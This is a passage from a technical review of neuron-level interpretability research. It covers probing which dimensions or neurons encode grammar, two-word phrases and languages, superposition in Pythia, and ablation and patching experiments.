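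To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues tested the classifier again with only the top or bottom tenth of the units. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all units. Without retraining, it fell to 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth. When they retrained the classifier on the units they had kept, it reached 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom tenth. The ranking puts more informative units first, but even the lowest-ranked units contain a lot of information.

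Much of this accuracy may come from recognising words. Giving every word its most common part of speech is correct 91.6% of the time, which is better than the retrained classifier on the top tenth. Word recognition is also another possible explanation for the difference between categories, since a few units are enough to respond to the names of the twelve months, whereas a classifier for nouns has to cover thousands of words.

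### One Gaussian for every subset

A ranking by weights doesn't measure how well a particular set of coordinates works together. An alternative is to add coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the probe, but choosing 50 of 768 coordinates this way would mean refitting a logistic regression about 37,000 times, once for each candidate set. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) avoided this by using a probe that had to be fitted only once.

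For each value *v* of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present for tense, they estimated the average $\mu_v$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ of the vectors of words with that value. They then assumed that these vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each value:

$$p(v\mid h)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_{v'},\Sigma_{v'})}$$

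If a whole vector is Gaussian, any subset *C* of its entries is Gaussian too, with average $\mu_{v,C}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{v,CC}$. A probe for dimensions 3, 17 and 40 therefore uses those three entries of each average and the matching rows and columns of each covariance matrix. It needs no refitting, because the average of dimension 3 and its covariance with dimension 17 don't depend on which other dimensions the probe uses.

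The weight a linear classifier gives a coordinate can depend on which other coordinates it uses. Suppose the first of two coordinates averages 1 higher on past-tense words than on present-tense ones, and the second has the same average on both. Within each tense, both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{past}}-\mu_{\text{present}})$, which is (2.78, −2.22). Dropping the second coordinate changes the best weight on the first from 2.78 to 1, although the first coordinate's averages and variance stay the same.

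Greedy selection with the Gaussian probe can also find some suppressor variables, because it scores each new dimension together with those it has already chosen. But the probe isn't linear, because each value of the attribute has its own covariance matrix, and the boundary between two values can be a curve such as an ellipse or a parabola. So the probe may succeed with dimensions that a linear probe or a single neuron could not use as well.

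### Ten dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages and at least 14 attributes, including tense, number, gender and case. They compared word vectors from fastText and BERT. fastText gives each word one fixed vector of 300 dimensions. BERT, a transformer, produces a different vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the sentence. The researchers used the 768-dimensional vectors from the last layer of multilingual BERT.

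The measure was the fraction of the total uncertainty about a grammatical attribute that the chosen dimensions removed. On average, about 10 dimensions were enough for fastText and about 35 for BERT, and adding more brought little improvement. With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, roughly twice BERT's score, but with 50 the gap was only 0.053. BERT's grammatical information is thus spread over more dimensions, although the difference is smaller relative to the size of the vectors, at 3.3% for fastText (10 of 300) and 4.6% for BERT (35 of 768).

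For nearly every language except the Indic ones, fastText's best two dimensions contained more information than BERT's. FastText's best 50 dimensions also contained more information for most attributes, but BERT did better on animacy, gender and number.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call these embedding dimensions "neurons", but neither model applies to them the kind of elementwise nonlinearity that gives MLP neurons a privileged basis. Rotating all of fastText's vectors would leave its training objective unchanged, because the objective depends only on dot products between vectors. The results therefore don't directly show how many MLP neurons represent tense or number. They may not even reveal much about the axes of the embeddings, since 35 dimensions might also be enough after a random rotation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did not run that control.

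The Gaussian assumption also fails for some dimensions. Adding a dimension can never reduce the true amount of information, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' estimates sometimes fell when they added more. They therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of the chosen dimensions, which makes their figures lower bounds. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) replaced the Gaussian with a probe that shares one set of parameters across all subsets of dimensions. It confirmed that the Gaussian fits some dimensions poorly, and its probes generally did better than ranking by linear weights.

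### How a strong classifier can hide a poor ranking

Dalvi and colleagues chose coordinates with one kind of classifier and tested the choice with the same kind. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did likewise with their own classifier. Antverg and Belinkov criticised this practice. To separate how well the coordinates were ranked from the power of the classifier, they combined each classifier with rankings from other methods.

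They used multilingual BERT on nine languages and 13 attributes, with vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the 768 dimensions by linear weights, by greedy selection with the Gaussian probe, and by mean difference. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top *k* dimensions of each ranking, for *k* up to 150. For comparison, they also tried each ranking in reverse and a random order.

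In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. For some attributes, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed dimensions than the linear classifier did with its own best dimensions. For others, the Gaussian classifier did worse than the linear one, even when the linear one used random or reversed dimensions.

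The Gaussian classifier's advantage came partly from memorisation. In Antverg and Belinkov's control tasks, the linear classifier was always more selective beyond a certain number of dimensions. Memorising words helps most with parts of speech, because many examples are common function words such as pronouns. The Gaussian classifier failed when few or no informative dimensions followed a Gaussian distribution.

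A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for each. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of dimensions, but worse on larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian ranking's greedy selection finds a few very informative dimensions but misses others, especially those that don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

Provably optimal selection partly answers this objection. If a solver has shown that no other set of *k* coordinates gives a lower training loss, a poor score can't result from a bad ranking of the coordinates. But the proof applies only to one classifier, one loss and one dataset. If a probe can lower its loss by recognising individual words, the optimal coordinates will be the ones that best identify those words. A researcher would still need a control task to detect this, and evidence that the model uses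 the chosen coordinates.

### Dimensions that encode grammar and dimensions the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a probe finds dimensions that encode a property, whether or not the model uses them. To test whether the model uses the top-ranked dimensions, they changed those dimensions and looked at the words the model then predicted. They ran these tests in English, Spanish and French.

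In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the model's error rate. When errors did appear, they were usually unrelated to the attribute. The model often predicted common words such as "and", or punctuation that made no sense.

Moving the dimensions worked better. To change a word from value *z* to value *z′*, they added

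$$\alpha_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,z'}-\bar h_j^{\,z}\right)$$

to each selected dimension *j*, where $\bar h_j^{\,z}$ is its average over words with value *z*. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the highest-ranked dimension and smaller for lower-ranked ones. They counted a success when the model predicted the same base word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" for "makes".

For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the 50 dimensions with the largest mean difference succeeded for 37% of words, with a total error rate of 49%. Setting the same dimensions to zero never succeeded and produced errors on only 1% of words. Ablation in general can therefore mislead, since a researcher who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that the model hardly uses these dimensions.

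The table gives success rates in layer 12. The numbers in brackets are how many dimensions Antverg and Belinkov had changed when further changes stopped helping much.

| Attribute | Linear weights | Gaussian probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
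| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The mean-difference ranking usually had the highest success rate, often with fewer dimensions, though it generally trailed the other two rankings in the probing experiments. The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for small probes, usually did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the dimensions that encode a property partly overlap with those the model uses.

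However, the test favours ranking by mean difference, because it changes each dimension in proportion to its mean difference, so this ranking selects the dimensions that the test moves furthest. A test that moved the vector by the same total distance for every ranking would be fairer. The changes are also large, up to eight times the normal difference between the two values, so they may take the vector well outside its usual range.

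The result also depends on the model. In XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, linear weights did about as well as mean difference overall, and much better for English tense in layer 7 (34% against 9%). In separate English, Spanish and French models, mean difference again did better in most cases. The Gaussian ranking generally did worse in XLM-R too, so there is evidence from more than one model that a good ranking for probing can be a poor one for intervention.

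### Grammar in newer models

Work on newer models confirms that grammar is easy to read from the residual stream, but doesn't establish how many dimensions are necessary. Li and Subramani tested 19 of their 25 models on English, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes identified the grammatical form of English words with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer, and of Turkish words with about 80% to 90%. The probes were less accurate at identifying a word's base form in later layers, and in Turkish that accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Training checkpoints of two models showed that grammatical form becomes readable early in training and changes little afterwards.

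Li and Subramani also shifted hidden states from one grammatical form towards another, such as from the past tense to the "-ing" form, by adding the difference between the two forms' average hidden states. This usually changed the form their probe detected. But such a shift is almost certain to change the output of a linear probe trained on those forms, so this is weaker evidence than a change in the model's predicted word.

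Li and Subramani's measurements also show a practical problem with choosing dimensions in newer models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, some activations reach about 8,000, while the largest in Llama 3 8B are around 30 to 40. Such extreme values make it especially important to standardise the dimensions before ranking them by mean difference. Their probes use every dimension, so it remains open whether a few dozen would be enough in these models, as they were in multilingual BERT.

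## Two-word phrases spread over a few neurons in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia's MLP neurons for two-word phrases such as "social security". MLP neurons have a privileged basis, whereas the 35 BERT dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found were embedding dimensions, which have no clear privileged basis. Three neurons together detected "social security" far better than any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

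### The phrases and their near misses

Tokenizers often split things that belong together. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space, but otherwise it becomes "Har" and "vard". Researchers call rejoining such pieces detokenization, and Gurnee and colleagues think it is one of the main functions of a model's early layers.

The researchers started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They dropped any phrase in which one word predicted the other with probability 0.3 or more. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room".

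For each phrase, they collected 24-token passages, 2,000 ending with the phrase and 8,000 ending with one of the near misses described earlier. Half of those 8,000 shared the phrase's first word and half shared its second. At these counts the full set would contain 210,000 passages, but the paper lists 167,959, so some phrases must have had fewer. The probes used the neurons' activations at the last token.

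In each Pythia layer, the attention and MLP blocks both take the residual stream from before that layer as input. The first MLP block therefore receives information only about the current token and can't detect a phrase, so the search begins at the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero).

### One neuron and three

For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from its near misses. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. For example, one neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

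Looking only at the neuron's strongest activations would have hidden this variety. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded its activations over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those examples might have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

They then took three neurons from one layer that responded to "social security". Each was mostly inactive when only one of the words was present, but other text could activate it more strongly than the phrase did. The sum of the three activations almost perfectly separated the phrase from every other combination of tokens they observed. The paper shows this result in histograms, without an error rate, and includes similar plots for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter model.

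A small invented example illustrates why the sum works:

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Another phrase that activates A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Another phrase that activates B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Another phrase that activates C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A threshold of 5 on the sum of the three neurons' activations picks out "social security", because the other phrases activate only one of the three. No threshold on a single neuron can do this, since each neuron responds more strongly to something else.

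### Why phrases suit this code

Only one two-word phrase can end at any token, out of the 2.5 billion pairs possible with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The phrases that activate A and C therefore can't both end at the same token. If they could, the sum would be 8 and the threshold would fail.

Because only one phrase can be present at a time, a layer can hold many more of them. Suppose each phrase adds 1 to each of three neurons. Under the earlier condition on shared neurons, two phrases may then share two of their three neurons, since the sum over a phrase's neurons is 3 when that phrase is present and at most 2 when another is. The 8,192 neurons in a layer of the one-billion-parameter model can form about 92 billion different trios. If two other features could be present at the same time, any two trios could share only one neuron, and the limit would be about 11 million.

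Phrases are also rare, which makes them more likely to share neurons. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, every neuron represented a single feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were.

This exclusivity holds only among sequences of the same length, however, so the same "security" can end both "social security" and "the social security". A neuron may also respond to properties of the wider passage, such as its topic, which can occur alongside any phrase.

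### Packing exclusive features into two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues give a construction in which two dimensions are enough to store any number of mutually exclusive features. Let *f* be a list of *n* features, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. Each feature *i* gets a direction $w_i$ in the plane, and the directions are equally spaced around a circle of radius α. If *W* is the matrix with these directions as its rows, the aim is to find α and a constant *b* such that

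$$f=\text{ReLU}\!\left(WW^{\top}f+b\right)$$

Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ stores the active feature as a point on the circle, and multiplying by *W* computes one readout for each feature. When feature *i* is active, the readout for feature *j*, before adding *b*, is

$$w_j\cdot w_i=\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi|i-j|}{n}\right)$$

The largest interference comes from the two neighbours on the circle. To bring their readouts down to zero and leave the active feature's readout at 1, the construction needs

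$$b=-\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right),\qquad \alpha^2\left(1-\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\right)=1$$

For five features, the angle between neighbours is 72 degrees, so α² is 1.447 and *b* is −0.447. If feature 1 is active, the readouts are:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before adding *b* | After adding *b* | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
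| 3 and 4 | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The recovery is exact as long as no two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their outputs are both 0, and feature 2, which lies between them on the circle, has an output of 0.447 even though it is absent.

Noise also limits how many features will fit in practice. For 100 features, α² is about 507 and *b* is about −506. Each readout multiplies any noise in the plane by α, which is 1.2 for five features and 22.5 for 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each dimension adds an error of about 0.06 to each readout with five features and about 1.1 with 100. The second error is larger than the gap between a present and an absent feature.

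### Large weights and negative biases in early layers

The construction needs longer weight vectors and a more negative constant, or bias, as *n* grows. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias and compared layers. (The paper's formula for this product in the construction gives only the bias, *b*, but both the product and *b* fall as *n* increases.) In all seven Pythia models, the early layers stood out for their large weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

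They call this evidence suggestive, and it is fairly weak. The construction uses one ReLU per feature, so it explains how to store features compactly but not how a layer could compute more features than it has neurons. A negative bias also has a simpler explanation, since even a neuron that detects a single phrase needs a negative bias to stay inactive when only one of the two words is present.

### Neurons against random combinations

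The comparison mentioned earlier, between neurons and random mixtures of neurons, is a stronger test. Gurnee and colleagues ran it on layers 1 to 4 of the one-billion-parameter model. From each group they took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference, trained a 1-sparse probe on each coordinate, and compared the 50 best by their F1 scores on held-out examples. They averaged the results for the mixtures over five random matrices.

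The neurons did better. Usually one to five of them scored notably higher than the rest, although all of the top 50 scored well. Probes on neurons also had lower log loss, as reported earlier alongside the kink, which supports this result.

Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the advantage of neurons because near misses are easy to tell apart from the phrase, possibly with the help of other clues. For example, a passage about pensions is more likely to contain "social security" than "national security", so a mixture that responds to the topic can score well without detecting the phrase.

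Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar advantage outside Pythia. They looked for the smallest set of coordinates that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. The sets of MLP neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, which are linear combinations of the same neurons. With a better selection method, they could replace all but about 200 neurons in the whole model with their averages and nearly preserve its preference for the correct verb. This supports the idea that neurons are meaningful units, but the study didn't measure how many neurons represent any one phrase.

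Superposition also requires more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues didn't count the features in a layer, and their 21 phrases are far fewer than its 8,192 neurons. They argue instead that ordinary text contains an enormous number of meaningful phrases, names and facts. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and probably recognises the names of more people than that. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what models appear to know, not on a measurement of what any one layer represents.

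### Superposition, union or conjunction

When one neuron predicts a feature badly but several together predict it well, the feature may be in superposition. It may instead be a *union* of narrower features, as when a network has separate neurons for different kinds of athlete and none for athletes in general. It may also be a *conjunction* of broader ones, like the earlier example of a living female soccer player.

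| Explanation | Neurons active on a positive example | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Usually one | Little outside the feature |
| Conjunction | All of them | Anything with that neuron's component |
| Superposition | All of them | Unrelated features |

Checking which neurons are active together can rule out a union, in which each neuron covers a different part of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that only one of their athlete neurons activated for each athlete, which fits a union rather than superposition. The three neurons for "social security" each respond to the phrase, which would be unlikely if each covered only some of its uses.

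Co-activation can't distinguish superposition from a conjunction, because all the neurons are active on a positive example in both cases. If one neuron detected "social" and another detected "security", each would respond when its word appeared without the other, but the phrase neurons mostly don't, which rules out the most obvious conjunction. The neurons also activate on a variety of unrelated text, which is evidence against other conjunctions, since each component of a conjunction should have a recognisable meaning.

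Precision and recall provide further evidence. If five kinds of athlete are equally common and a neuron responds to only one of them, then as a detector of athletes it has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. A neuron for women, used to detect living female soccer players, has a recall of 1 but low precision, because most women don't play soccer professionally.

High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, while high recall with low precision suggests that it represents something broader or is polysemantic. All the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, as superposition predicts, but a neuron for a broader feature would show the same pattern. Researchers also have to choose a sensible threshold, because lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision.

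Two neurons in the largest Pythia model show how precision and recall can guide a closer look. One had high recall but low precision for passive verbs: it activated on all of them, but also on adjacent prepositions and some past participles that modify a noun. The other had high precision but low recall for verbs in general, activating on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, so a probe for such a category may need several neurons simply because the model divides grammar differently.

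### Phrases computed over several layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed one layer at a time, but a model may build up its representation of a phrase over several layers. In the post series *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's two-token name to their sport. MLP layers 2 to 6 were enough to identify the sport with 86% accuracy.

When a Google DeepMind team blocked one MLP layer's effect on another, performance dropped significantly, so later layers were using the results of earlier ones. The team concluded that the simplest account, in which many neurons work independently, each detecting a set of full names directly from the tokens, was "clearly false".

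They also measured how much of each neuron's response depended on the combination of both names. For a neuron's average activation *E*, with *A* standing for the first name and *B* for the surname, they computed

$$E(A,B)-E(\text{not }A,B)-E(A,\text{not }B)+E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B)$$

This quantity is zero if the neuron just adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the pair. Among neurons that directly influenced the predicted sport, a median of about 23% of this quantity arose in the neuron's own GELU, and earlier layers produced the rest. The team cautions that the measurement involved many subjective choices.

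Using several layers helps because a neuron that detects more than one two-word phrase can also respond to wrong combinations of their words. Suppose that the stream adds the information from the two tokens, and that a neuron responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". Its inputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" then add up to the same total as its inputs for the two real names, so it must respond to at least one of the wrong combinations. A neuron that detects both "social security" and "prime factors" has the same problem with "social factors" and "prime security". A later layer can correct such errors, and so can adding up several neurons if each responds to a different set of phrases.

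If later layers refine the result of earlier ones, some of the neurons that a probe finds in layer 3 may respond to a phrase that layer 1 already detected. In that case, counting the neurons in any one layer underestimates how many the model uses in total. Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation of the phrase neurons, so their results don't show which of these neurons the model's performance depends on.

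### Evidence from small networks

Researchers can inspect every weight of a small network, and several have found codes like the one for phrases. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on logical formulas such as "*x* and *y*, or *u* and *v*". The networks often assigned a group of neurons to each pair, and every neuron in the group computed approximately ReLU(*x* + *y* − *b*). The groups overlapped, so individual neurons served several pairs. The three neurons for "social security" follow the same pattern, since each responds to the whole phrase.

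Which neurons a feature uses may be largely arbitrary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, replaced the shared code their network had learned with codes of their own. After they reduced the overlap between features, the loss was 12% higher than the trained network's for codes in which every neuron served the same number of features, and 36% higher for random codes. Without reducing the overlap, the loss was 67% and 90% higher. So performance depended mainly on how little the features' groups of neurons overlapped and how evenly they used the neurons, and hardly at all on which neurons were in each group.

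Training doesn't always produce such a code. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small network trained to compute pairwise ANDs.

### Words split into several tokens

All seven models in the phrase experiment belong to one family, were trained on the same data and have at most 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold in larger models, and later work supports part of the account. For Shabalin and Piotrowski's 1,500 phrases, for instance, probe scores were again near-perfect even though the strongest activations included unrelated text.

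In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested how twelve models from eight families combine pieces of words. They split words that are normally a single token in two, then compared the model's late hidden state with its state for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, the two states were very similar when "poor" was split into "po" and "or", but much less similar when "error" was split into "err" and "or".

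To find the cause, they copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their second piece, copying the layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one, as the phrase neurons would require. Both stages appeared in all twelve models, though in some they spanned as many as ten layers.

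Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that the similarity changed smoothly. They take this as evidence that the MLP transforms its input continuously rather than looking words up as discrete entries. But they scaled the output after the neurons' nonlinearity, so the result could be just as smooth if every neuron sharply detected particular words.

Their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it excludes names and phrases that tokenizers always split. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaplan and colleagues used such words and tried to recover all of a word's tokens from a single hidden state. Busigin and Pinter credit Kaplan and colleagues with showing that the whole word becomes readable at its last token in the early to middle layers. Both studies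 examined whole hidden states or blocks, so they do not show whether other models also use only a few neurons for each word.

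## Language-detecting neurons and the neurons that read them

Gurnee and colleagues expected models to represent languages differently from two-word phrases, because a phrase ends at a single token while the language of a text affects almost every token in it. A feature for French helps a model predict nearly every next word of a French text, so interference with that feature would worsen many predictions. Features of this kind can also occur together, as when a Python file contains French comments, and this makes them harder to represent in superposition. A model might therefore give each of them its own neuron.

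Gurnee and colleagues trained 1-sparse probes to predict the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and which part of the Pile a text came from, such as patents or emails. Each dataset had nine categories. The probes used each neuron's average activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. The researchers found single neurons that seemed to detect French, Go code and US patent documents.

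### What an average over a passage hides

A neuron that responds only to French nouns can look like a French detector when its activations are averaged. Averaging can also make a very weak signal look strong. Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only 0.2 higher on French tokens than on others. A threshold on its activation would classify about 54% of single tokens correctly. If the tokens were independent, averaging 512 of them would reduce the standard deviation to 0.044, and a threshold on the average would classify about 99% of passages correctly. The real gain is smaller because tokens in the same passage are correlated. But a high score on averages doesn't mean that later blocks could read the language from the neuron at any one token.

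The parliamentary texts are also all similar in style and subject, so Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected a style or topic instead of a language.

They therefore recorded the neurons' activations on every token and compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", for example, but a neuron in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model activated on it only in Go code. Since the token is the same in every language, the neuron must respond to the surrounding text.

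The check also revealed exceptions. Many of the code neurons were inactive in comments, and the French neuron activated on French names in text that wasn't in French. Gurnee and colleagues believe that each of these neurons represents one feature, but stress that this is very hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would miss it.

A neuron can detect context only if attention brings it information about other tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention broadly, mostly regardless of what each token is. Together, these heads produce an approximately linear summary of the surrounding text, which first-layer neurons can read. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

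### Switching off one neuron

To test whether the models used the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero on every token. This increased the loss on French passages by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

The two figures may not be directly comparable. The paper doesn't say what text the second figure refers to. Also, the context neurons it shows as examples detect a text's language in the smallest model but its source in the largest. The effect could therefore differ because of the feature as well as the model's size.

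If the drop is due to size, one possible explanation is that the larger model has other neurons that carry the same information. Later layers may also be able to identify the language in other ways, for example from nearby words. Or each neuron may do less. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest (524,288 versus 12,288), and ablating one neuron has an effect 40 times smaller. With only two models, the match could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the same work were divided among proportionally more neurons.

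Ablating groups of neurons could help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are redundant, removing them all should do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If each has a small separate role, the damage from removing the group should roughly equal that sum. If the model has another way to identify the language, removing the whole group should do little damage.

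If larger models split broad features among narrower neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues suggested for words in capital letters, each neuron could plausibly play a smaller role, because ablating it would affect only part of the text. To study this splitting, Gurnee and colleagues propose training a probe to predict a broad neuron's activation in a small model from the summed activations of a few narrower neurons in a larger one.

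### A German neuron and its readers

Gurnee and colleagues' ablations measured how much the French neuron mattered, but not how its output affected the model's predictions. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues traced this for a German-detecting neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained a 1-sparse probe for each neuron on activations from German and English text, and tested it on 4,000 others. Neuron 669 in layer 3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.97. Because the probes only had to distinguish German from English, this score doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to other languages.

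To ablate the neuron, they fixed it at its average activation on English text. This removes the signal that a text is German but leaves any constant contribution that other parts of the model may depend on. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

The neuron can affect predictions in two ways. Its output stays in the residual stream and goes straight to the unembedding, which is the direct effect, and it also changes what later attention and MLP blocks compute, which is the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues separated them by patching:

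1. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of all later layers. They then ablated the neuron and ran the model again with the saved activations in place, so that the later layers could not respond to the ablation.
2. To measure the indirect effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated. They then inserted these into a run where the neuron itself was left alone.

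Both effects were large. To understand the direct effect, they multiplied the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. The neuron strongly raised the scores of 188 common German tokens and had an average effect close to zero on 188 common English ones.

The indirect effect came from what Quirke and colleagues call contextual n-grams. Later MLP layers recognise the beginning of a common German sequence of tokens and predict the next one, but only when the German neuron is active. A simplified reader would compute ReLU($p+g-1$), like the earlier neuron for a pair of features, where *p* is 1 if the preceding tokens match the sequence and *g* is 1 if the text is German. They speculate that this reduces interference, because neurons that detect sequences may partly activate on unrelated text, and requiring the German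 signal would stop this in English text.

The test used 189 three-token sequences, selected because the model predicted them well and they depended heavily on the German neuron. Candidates were placed after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens to check that the effect came from the sequence itself. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the selected sequences, almost entirely through the indirect effect. Because of the selection, this result shows that such sequences exist but not how common they are. The selection also inflates the relative increase, since the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a low initial loss.

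Quirke and colleagues don't identify individual neurons that read the German signal, and they note that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with single neurons. So although one neuron can detect German, the computation that uses its output seems to be spread over several neurons, as the two-word phrases are.

### The order in which the parts formed

EleutherAI released copies of the Pythia models from many points in training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part appeared. The table combines their measurements for the German neuron.

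| Checkpoint | German neuron | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Forms rapidly, as the model also learns the sequences | Little effect on the sequences |
| 13 | F1 score of 0.9 | Still low |
| 20 | Still improving | Loss on German text rises by 0.4% |
| 30 | F1 score of 0.97 | Effect on the sequences begins to grow |
| 100 | Already accurate | Loss on German text rises by over 10% |

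The model could therefore detect German and predict the sequences before it connected the two. A probe trained at checkpoint 20 would have found a very good German neuron, although the model hardly used it. This is direct evidence that a neuron can detect a feature accurately well before the rest of the network depends on that neuron.

It is less clear why the connection formed at all. The model's loss on the sequences had mostly levelled off before it came to depend on the German neuron, so the connection brought little visible improvement. The sudden early progress also happened while the learning rate was gradually increasing, so it may partly reflect the training schedule.

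Quirke and colleagues found 229 other neurons that detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at one or more checkpoints, but most lost this ability soon after checkpoint 10, and ablating them individually had no noticeable effect. If the researchers had chosen one of these instead of neuron 669, they might have concluded that the model didn't use single neurons to represent language.

### Neurons for gender, occupation and being alive

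In the fully trained model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, how well biographical neurons predicted a feature did not match how the model used them. To find these neurons, they took names from Wikidata, a public database, and searched the Pile for passages that mentioned those people. They included each name at most three times to limit the influence of any neuron specific to one famous person.

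Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a few worked examples, asked it to classify other people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and ablated single neurons. The model's performance barely changed. They attribute this either to other neurons that carry the same information or to earlier layers that had already computed the fact.

Two further interventions could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could use iterative pruning to find all the neurons in the layer that predict the fact, then ablate them. They could also remove the fact's direction from the residual stream just before the layer, at every token.

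| Intervention | If several neurons in this layer compute the fact | If earlier layers computed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one neuron | Little change | Little change |
| Ablate all the neurons in the layer that predict it | Answers get worse | Little change |
| Remove it from the stream before the layer | Little change | Answers get worse |

If both interventions make the answers worse, both explanations may be partly right. If neither does, the model may be getting its answers another way. For gender, it could often use the first name, which the probes didn't see.

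The test may also have been too insensitive. Loss changes with any change in the probability of the next token, but a classification changes only if the ablation changes which answer scores highest. An ablation that raised the loss by 0.2% would rarely do this. A researcher could instead measure the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

The neurons' labels may also be too narrow. Neurons labeled as detecting a particular kind of athlete generally activated on anything to do with the sport, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to detect Canadian topics. Ablating a neuron like this might affect sports reports more than questions about a person's occupation.

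### Language neurons in newer models

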